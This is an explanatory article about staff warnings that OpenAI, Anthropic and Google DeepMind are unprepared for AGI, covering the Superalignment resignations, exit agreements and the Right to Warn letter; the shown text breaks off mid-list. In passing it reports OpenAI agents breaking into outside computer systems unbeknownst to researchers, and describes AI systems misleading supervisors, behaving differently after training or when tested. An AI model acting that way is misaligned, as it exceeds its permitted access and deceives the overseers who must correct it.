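# Warnings by AI company staff that their companies are not ready for AGI

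## What the warnings are about and who gives them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, and several companies intend to build it. Since 2024, current and former staff of three of these companies have said publicly that their employers are not prepared for it. The three are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Some spoke on the day they resigned, some before a US Senate committee, and a few while still employed.

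The speakers and their companies mostly agree on the size of the stakes. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it feared a race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". They disagree about whether the companies are preparing in proportion to what they themselves expect. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, told senators in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that the companies expect AGI to be enormously consequential but their approach to its safety does not reflect that, a mismatch she found jarring.

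### AGI, alignment and the labs

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, described it in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) as systems that could act on their own for long periods and do most jobs people do. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, contrasts OpenAI's wording with a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, which divides AGI into five levels. The lowest, "Emerging", requires only that a system match unskilled people at non-physical tasks. A model could therefore count as low-level AGI on DeepMind's scale and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition, so a predicted date for AGI depends on which definition is used.

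Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans in almost every field. Many researchers expect it to follow AGI, and one route they discuss is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs. Toner listed seven companies that explicitly aim to build AGI (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI) and said that their scientists and engineers take this goal entirely seriously, regardless of what outsiders think.

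Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Saunders said that human supervisors usually do this by rewarding a system when it appears to be doing the right thing. This favours whatever behaviour looks good to the supervisors, which comes close to favouring good work as long as they can tell good work from bad. Once a system can do things that its supervisors cannot follow, it may earn the same reward by misleading them, or by behaving well in training and differently afterwards. Testing does not fully solve this problem. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, pointed out in an October 2026 essay that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

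The labs' main public answer to such risks is the safety framework, a set of published rules that Toner called "if-then commitments." If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, the company must have stated protections in place. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI uses its framework to track abilities that could create severe new risks, including misuse and cyberattacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). When Toner testified, all three frameworks were voluntary, and each company had written its own.

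### Four parts of readiness

A lab is ready for AGI if it has what it needs to build and run such a system safely. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's adviser on AGI readiness, left the company in October 2024, he distinguished between whether a lab is ready today and whether it is on course to be ready in time. Readiness also has several parts, and a lab can have some without the others. Four of them cover nearly all the insiders' complaints.

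Some warnings concern the lack of a method for aligning systems smarter than the people who supervise them. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, and it set up the Superalignment team to find one. Saunders told the Senate in 2024 that the team no longer existed and that "no one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled". This criticism applies to the field as much as to OpenAI, since no rival lab had such a method either. Toner called existing techniques bandaids that would probably not hold as the systems grew smarter.

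Safeguards against misuse are a more familiar kind of engineering. A lab has to find out what harm a model could help someone do, then prevent users from getting that help. Saunders's example was o1, a model that OpenAI announced a few days before he testified, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He credited OpenAI with pioneering parts of the testing that reveals such abilities. But he said the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and he thought there was a real risk that it would miss a dangerous ability in a later model.

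The models also need protection from theft. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so.

Governance determines whether the other three parts have any effect when they get in the way of a product. It covers who may approve or stop a launch, what they know when they decide, and whether anyone can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI was unusual in having a nonprofit board with power over the whole company. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for him to be reinstated (Lovely, 2024, *OpenAI is nothing without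 its people*), and he soon returned. Toner concluded from her time on that board that internal guardrails are fragile "when money is on the line". Thirteen current and former lab employees likewise doubted, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that special corporate structures could offset the financial incentive to avoid oversight.

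The parts of readiness depend on one another. A careful board cannot have its staff apply an alignment method that nobody has invented, and a good method is of little use if the launch date leaves no time to apply it. A company may also have problems with its principles that have little to do with AGI. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned as a researcher at OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In the same week Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left with a letter about a "world in peril" from several crises at once. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* describes the grave concerns both raised, but neither argument depended on whether a lab was ready for AGI.

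### Facts, forecasts and judgements

Insiders make reports of fact, forecasts and judgements, often within a single paragraph, and each needs a different kind of check. Saunders's testimony contains all three. He reported that engineers could bypass OpenAI's access controls, forecast that somebody could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, and judged that OpenAI cannot make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. That judgement was his reason for resigning.

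Somebody already has the evidence to check a report of fact. For the access controls, it would be system logs, security reviews from the period and the word of other engineers with the same permissions. For a rushed safety test, it would be the date the testers received the model, the launch date and the tests they had planned to run. Outsiders rarely see any of this, so they compare the insider's account with the company's reply, and much then depends on wording. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report of the breakup. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity,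 biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The two accounts of who does the work are similar. Most of the dispute is about the word "disbanded", and neither account gives much information about whether the testing got worse.

Toner proposed independent audits, in which a company would show confidential material to vetted outsiders who could confirm or deny its claims about itself without publishing its secrets. Brundage saw a practical obstacle, writing in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that nobody has yet worked out how a lab can credibly demonstrate that it is safe while protecting valuable and potentially dangerous intellectual property. He thought this was one reason labs cut corners, because each assumes the others are doing so and cannot check.

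Forecasts are harder to check because the evidence does not exist yet. In September 2024, Saunders called AGI within three years plausible. If it has not arrived by September 2027, that alone will not prove him wrong, because he only called it plausible. Toner reported that many people in the companies thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years and some within one to three, and she added that there is no good neutral way to decide between such views. One can still ask forecasters for probabilities and a definition of AGI, and check how their shorter-term predictions turned out. The most important forecast here concerns readiness. Saunders said that he and others who had resigned doubted OpenAI would be ready in time, which depends on how fast both capabilities and safety work progress. He could be wrong about the date of AGI and still be right that it would arrive before OpenAI was ready.

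A judgement compares what a company does with what it ought to do, so two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much care is enough. A judgement is easier to examine when the speaker names a standard. Robinson thought labs should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy, so that one human error does not lead to disaster. A critic might reply that engineers learned over decades how reactors fail, and that AI developers do not yet know which layers to build. Toner's standard was that a launch should wait until the system clears a safety bar, whereas in some companies the launch date determines how much safety work is done beforehand. A company's own safety framework can also serve as the standard, and it has an advantage over the others, because whether a company broke its own rule is close to a question of fact.

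Many of the best-known warnings state a judgement but not the facts behind it. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Such judgements are presumably based on particular meetings, budgets and refusals, and contracts may be part of the reason staff so rarely describe them. The signatories of the 2024 letter said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. OpenAI had also made departing staff promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Lovely recounts that this practice came to light after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and went to the press. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a vague warning comes from someone who has nothing specific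 to report or from someone who is not allowed to report it.

### What each job lets a person see

No single job at a lab gives a view of all four parts of readiness. Alignment researchers such as Leike see which techniques work, which fail, and how much computing power and staff the company gives them. They are the best witnesses on whether a method exists, but they would not normally hear what executives discuss with investors.

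Capabilities researchers make the models stronger. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, was one of them. He worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Someone in that job can see how quickly models are improving, often well before the public does. That knowledge is directly relevant to Coxon's main worry, recursive self-improvement, but less relevant to how well the company's security or misuse testing works.

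A policy adviser sees more of the company than technical staff do, but less of the code. Brundage started OpenAI's programme for external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults before release. He also led work on the company's first system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model, and then advised the executives and the board on readiness. He knew what advice he had given, but an adviser usually has to infer whether the leadership means to act on it.

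Robinson oversaw the safety reports on twelve launches of advanced models in three and a half years at OpenAI, and he led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. He could therefore see what the tests found, how much time the testers had before each launch and what went into the published reports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he called the company's culture "broken", a criticism of a process he had helped to run.

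Board members can question the chief executive and vote to remove him, which no researcher can do, but most of what they know about the models comes from the managers they are supposed to supervise. They are well placed to report on governance, but they would usually hear of a rushed test secondhand, if at all.

Most of the speakers in the table had left their companies or were leaving. The exceptions were five of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter, four at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Starting in July 2026, other current employees publicly called for slower development.

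| Date | Speaker | Position | Company | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, resigning | OpenAI | Products came before safety |
| May 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Former employee | OpenAI | Leavers had to promise silence to keep their equity |
| 4 June 2024 | Thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter | Current and former employees | OpenAI (11), Google DeepMind (2) | Staff could not safely speak about risks |
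| 17 September 2024 | William Saunders | Former member of technical staff | OpenAI | Weak security, hurried testing, no method for controlling AGI |
| 17 September 2024 | Helen Toner | Former board member | OpenAI | Internal guardrails gave way under commercial pressure |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, leaving | OpenAI | No frontier lab was ready |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, resigning | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Labs were racing towards self-improving AI |
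| October 2026 | David Robinson | Former lead on safety reports | OpenAI | Too little care and redundancy between launches |

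## The resignations from OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team with four years to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. They expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training models on people's ratings, to stop working once people could no longer judge the answers. They admitted that OpenAI had nothing to replace it.

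The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align stronger systems step by step. This required a way to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by having other AI systems help judge them. It also required automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. To check the whole process, the team meant to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its techniques caught them. Sutskever and Leike did not promise success, but they hoped that even a failure would help others to plan. They would count the problem as solved only if their evidence convinced the machine learning and safety community.

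The plan needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of what it had secured to date, spread over the four years. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

### Sutskever and Leike leave

Sutskever stopped working with the team long before he left the company. As a board member, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and gave Altman the news. When the staff rebelled, he said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, voted to bring Altman back, and then gave up his board seat. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune magazine, reported that Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI. According to some earlier reports, he was still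 leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that he had no access to its work after late November.

Ilya Sutskever announced his formal departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and his statement contained no warning. He wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024) and praised Altman and the other leaders. He suggested that he was leaving for a project that was personal to him.

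Sutskever gave a very different account in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, another co-founder, claimed that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich its insiders. Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had spent a year gathering evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty and had put it into a 52-page document. He had helped to remove Altman six months before writing his warm farewell, so the farewell is weak evidence of what he thought. His testimony also helped OpenAI's defence. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he said Musk had never negotiated special promises when funding the nonprofit.

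Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever and explained why in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May.

### Leike's complaints

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. He was concerned that the company was not on course to get these problems right, so his warning was about whether it would be ready in time, not whether it was ready then. He did not say how OpenAI divided its effort or what division would have satisfied him, so an outsider cannot test the complaint from the thread alone.

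Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", according to 10News. He conceded that the company needed to do more safety work, but not that it had put products first.

Leike's complaint about computing power was narrower and easier to check. He wrote that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled for compute, and had found it harder and harder to do its research. Companies normally keep records of budgets, requests for chips and refusals, and several other people had seen the same decisions.

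Leike's best-known criticism, that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products," was also his broadest. He named no product or skipped check, although OpenAI had demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, only days earlier. Anyone trying to prove or refute the claim would first have to decide which processes he meant. His research on future systems also gave him only a partial view of the checks that other teams ran before a launch.

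### The promise of 20% of the computing power

Four days after the thread, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it had promised. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs, their equity or both. They said the team's computing power came out of the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that the team received far less than 20%. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, while Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

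The team still produced some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One source told Kahn that the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how it meant to calculate the 20%, which one of the sources said it never explained. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the last. In the last case, OpenAI could have supplied very little by May 2024 without yet breaking its promise. The company had also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that other teams' work counted. It did not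 make either argument to Kahn. The argument about timing also became much weaker when OpenAI closed the team in its first year, because the team could no longer use any computing power supplied later.

Five of Kahn's sources backed Leike and said that the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023, but one said that it had troubled the team from the beginning. If the five are right, a likely cause is the loss of Sutskever, whom sources described as the only member with enough standing inside the company to win arguments over chips. But if the shortage was there from the beginning, OpenAI was giving the team fewer chips than promised within months of the announcement, while its chief scientist was still leading the team.

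The sources all agreed that the team never got anywhere near 20%. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, and stronger evidence because they differed on other points. But they were all close to the same team and may have repeated one another's complaints, and people who receive a share do not necessarily know the total. OpenAI's allocation records from July 2023 to May 2024 would show how much the team got.

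### Daniel Kokotajlo's reasons

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left OpenAI in April 2024, the month before Leike. OpenAI also dismissed the Superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April. After Kokotajlo joined in 2022, the company asked him to forecast AI's progress. He told The New York Times that this work convinced him that the industry would reach AGI by 2027 and that AGI would very probably do catastrophic harm. He urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more time on safeguards rather than on making the models smarter.

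He wrote on LessWrong that he had quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of ...", according to Gizmodo. This prediction would have mattered much less to him if he had expected AGI in 2060, though it does not depend on AGI arriving in 2027. He had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so he could say more about his reasons than most people who left.

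Kokotajlo said the most in an August 2024 interview, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He thought that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails". By his count, about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Those who left included co-founder John Schulman and researchers such as Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", but acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone who left. He could observe the headcount, but he was partly guessing at the motives. The count also depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher, since some former Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

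He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. A governance researcher is in a good position to notice this, and drafts and editorial comments could confirm it. He had weaker support for his claim that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been "consolidating power" since November 2023, because he admitted that he couldn't see what happened in private and was reporting how it felt.

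Kokotajlo also objected to OpenAI's approach to regulation. He recalled a 2022 plan for AI companies to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and use the results as a template for laws. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful models, and he called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. He and William Saunders wrote in a letter that the company's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith. They said they had resigned because they lost trust that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly, The Decoder reported. Many people outside the company thought that such laws would stifle innovation, so OpenAI's opposition to the bill does not prove bad faith.

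The prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought in 2024 that AGI was decades away and that fears of it were overblown. If they were right, OpenAI lost little by closing its superintelligence team. But OpenAI could hardly make that argument, because less than a year earlier it had said that superintelligence might arrive by 2030.

### Altman and Brockman's reply

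Altman and Brockman together published the longer answer to Leike that Altman had promised. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprinted it in full. The two thanked Leike and defended OpenAI's record. They wrote that the company had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance before this was popular, and helped develop ways of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks. They also cited the work that went into releasing GPT-4 safely, the monitoring for abuse that followed, and the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted in 2023.

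They also accepted that the next stage would be harder, as they expected future systems to take actions on a user's behalf, which would require "an enormous amount of foundational work". The problems they listed included scalable oversight, which was also one of the Superalignment team's main subjects. It means supervising work that people find hard to judge. They said they did not know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and that it would be acceptable if this delayed the releases.

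Altman and Brockman did not mention computing power, the 20% promise or the closure of the team, so they neither confirmed nor denied Leike's most checkable complaint. They answered his broader complaint by describing their approach to making AI safe, often called iterative deployment, which was to test each model closely, learn from its use and strengthen the safeguards as the stakes rise. They wrote, "There's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI", and they thought that experience with real systems would help to show the way.

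Both sides agreed that nobody yet had a method for controlling a superintelligence, but they differed over how to look for one. Kahn read the reply as a move towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. The argument for this approach is that researchers learn more from systems they can examine than from systems they have to imagine. It works well as long as developers notice failures and can repair the damage. OpenAI had founded the Superalignment team because it expected that people would one day be unable to notice such failures. However, Sutskever and Leike had also written in 2023 that they could study many of these problems on existing models. The disagreement was therefore about how many resources to devote to problems that current products do not yet have.

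OpenAI also closed the team. It told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them, and confirmed on the day of Leike's thread that it was integrating them into its wider research. A few days later, OpenAI (2024) wrote in an update for the AI summit in Seoul that safety work had always happened across the company. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued for the change but granted that critics had good reason to doubt it. Researchers who work beside the people building the models may influence them more than a separate team would. But a separate team has its own leaders to argue for its budget, and its members are harder to move on to the next product. Sutskever still thought in 2026 that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", though he was not neutral, since he had co-led it.

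### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI announced a new board committee, called Safety and Security, to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. It gave the committee 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had begun training its next frontier model. According to Fortune (2024), the directors on the committee were chief executive Sam Altman, board chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman.

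The review ended in September 2024. The committee recommended independent governance of safety and security, stronger security measures, more openness about safety work, cooperation with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models. OpenAI said it was adopting these recommendations. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board in August, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024).

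Altman left the committee, and its powers grew. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch, whereas before it could only make recommendations. OpenAI (2025) confirmed this in a February update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, adding that the committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved.

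These changes removed the most obvious conflict of interest. The committee can delay launches, but its members are still OpenAI directors, who rely on the company's managers for the information they need to use that power well. Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 until November 2023, testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed, but "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses its power, because they learn of its decisions only if OpenAI publishes them.

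The committee still existed in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it. Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano would also be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. He was appointed after several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's researchers.

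### What the court heard and what stayed open

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that she had watched the company become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account, from a different team, supports part of Leike's best-known line. She was also a safety worker, though, and had left because she saw no openings at OpenAI for the work she wanted to do. The newspaper also reported her saying that she learned of the plan to disband Superalignment at the end of 2024, but OpenAI had confirmed it that May. The May confirmation is better evidence of the date, and the discrepancy does not affect her general observation.

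OpenAI's lawyers offered a different explanation for the commercial turn, asking Campbell whether she understood that AI development needs massive amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI received through its deals with Microsoft. She acknowledged that commercial products need it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If OpenAI has to build the most capable models itself to fulfil its mission, selling products also funds safety research. Otherwise, the products compete with that research for chips, which is what Leike's team said had happened to it.

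The court heard less evidence that could settle whether OpenAI neglected its safety processes. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance hired by Musk's side, said that no board could accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove it had happened. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's suit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether the company gave safety research enough priority.

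OpenAI has disputed the general charge of carelessness. A spokesperson told Goldman in 2024 that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". Its record with existing models does not answer Leike's other worry, that it was not on course to handle much more capable ones. Christiano raised a similar concern in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), writing that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's own practices, and he was encouraged that its board and leadership took the problem seriously. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather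 than the output of a precise model.

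## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

Before May 2024, former OpenAI employees rarely criticised the company in public. On 17 May, the day of Leike's thread, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported much of the reason. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. In a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she wrote that it barred signatories from ever criticising the company, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

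### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Employees earned these units gradually and were supposed to own them once they vested. Business Insider explains that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay because people accept a lower starting salary for the chance of a large gain. Someone who left OpenAI after several years could therefore have most of their wealth tied up in the company.

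New OpenAI employees agreed in their contracts that when they left, they would sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company, or forfeit even their vested units. The contract did not show them what else the release would contain. When they resigned, OpenAI sent them the full document and gave them little time to decide. It also required them to promise not to criticise the company and to keep the terms secret, so employees who wanted to remain free to speak had to give up pay they had already earned.

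*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks after Piper's report, quotes some of the wording. The employee had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". A single liability clause covered breaches of confidentiality, non-disparagement, non-competition and non-solicitation (a promise not to lure away staff or clients). The post originally interpreted another clause, on "non-interference", as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it was only meant to stop departing staff from stealing the company's business relationships. The post was updated to include his correction and a note that he might be right.

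OpenAI could also pressure leavers by letting them keep their units but excluding them from share sales. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff can usually turn their units into cash only when the company arranges a sale. Leavers excluded from these sales might wait years for the money, or never receive it.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to take back equity that had already vested. A court might not have enforced the agreements, since contract law generally requires each side to give something in return for a new promise, and OpenAI was offering departing employees what they already owned. But to find out, an employee would have had to risk the equity and pay for a lawsuit against a much richer opponent.

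Hilton wrote on 24 May 2024 that he had signed the agreement when he left, a little over a year earlier, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune (2024) reprints the post). His account shows that the threat of losing equity worked on at least one person who later had criticisms to make. It is also a reason not to read much into the silence of others who left before May 2024.

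### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly around the time of AGI, did not sign the exit agreement. He told The New York Times that his vested units were worth about $1.7 million and made up the great majority of his net worth. He expected to lose all of it.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign mattered more than his seniority would suggest because the agreement had a secrecy clause. People who signed could not warn others about it, so each departing employee faced it alone. OpenAI's arrangement therefore depended on nearly everyone signing. Because Kokotajlo had not signed, he could describe the terms to colleagues, reporters and the public.

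Kokotajlo had nothing obvious to gain by giving up so much money, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is not evidence that his forecasts were right, since people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

### Altman's apology and the leaked documents

Altman replied on X on Saturday 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, because "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He conceded that the provision should never have been in the company's documents and said he "did not know this was happening and I should have". OpenAI had begun correcting its exit papers about a month earlier, he said, around the time Kokotajlo left. He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him. Under this promise Kokotajlo would keep his equity after all.

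The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents that made the apology harder to accept. One, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that handled employees' equity. These papers gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' units. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed similar documents and that Vox had drawn on hundreds of leaked papers showing a pattern of high-pressure tactics.

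Altman signed his approval of the provision thirteen months before he said that he had not known. His signature does not prove that he knew how OpenAI was using it, because chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have drafted. "This" in his apology may also have referred to the pressure that staff put on departing employees, not to the provision itself. Either his apology was false or he was unaware of a power that shaped what the public could learn about his company.

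His statement that OpenAI never took back any equity may well be true, since no former employee has publicly contradicted it. But it does little to answer the complaint. Hilton and others kept quiet because they feared losing their equity, and OpenAI would never have to carry out the threat if everyone gave in to it.

### The release from the terms

Within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI began writing to former staff to say that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return. A few senior people may have negotiated such mutual agreements. OpenAI released Hilton, which is why he could write publicly about what he had signed.

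Outsiders could not easily check how many people received the message, because anyone who had not received it remained under the secrecy clause and could not safely say so. The "canaries" in the title of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* refer to a way around this. People the company has released can say they are free, so others who stay silent when asked may still be under the agreement. The method is imperfect, because some people just don't want to discuss a former employer.

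On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote on X that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. This change went further than his offer to fix the agreements of anyone who contacted him.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could disclose them. Anthropic's terms were much less severe than OpenAI's, but it started removing them only after the reports about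 OpenAI.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

Thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* less than three weeks after Piper's report. They wrote that AI could bring unprecedented benefits but also posed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could end in human extinction. They pointed out that the companies, governments and independent experts had all acknowledged these risks. They did not ask the labs to stop or slow down.

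The signatories argued that staff needed protection because the companies held a great deal of private information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. The signatories doubted that every company would share it voluntarily, given the money at stake. Until governments supervised the labs effectively, employees would be among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law would not help employees much, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and most of the risks in question involved nothing illegal.

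This argument does not depend on showing that any particular lab is careless. Even a company that believes it is careful can be wrong, and its staff may notice before anyone else does. The signatories accordingly asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
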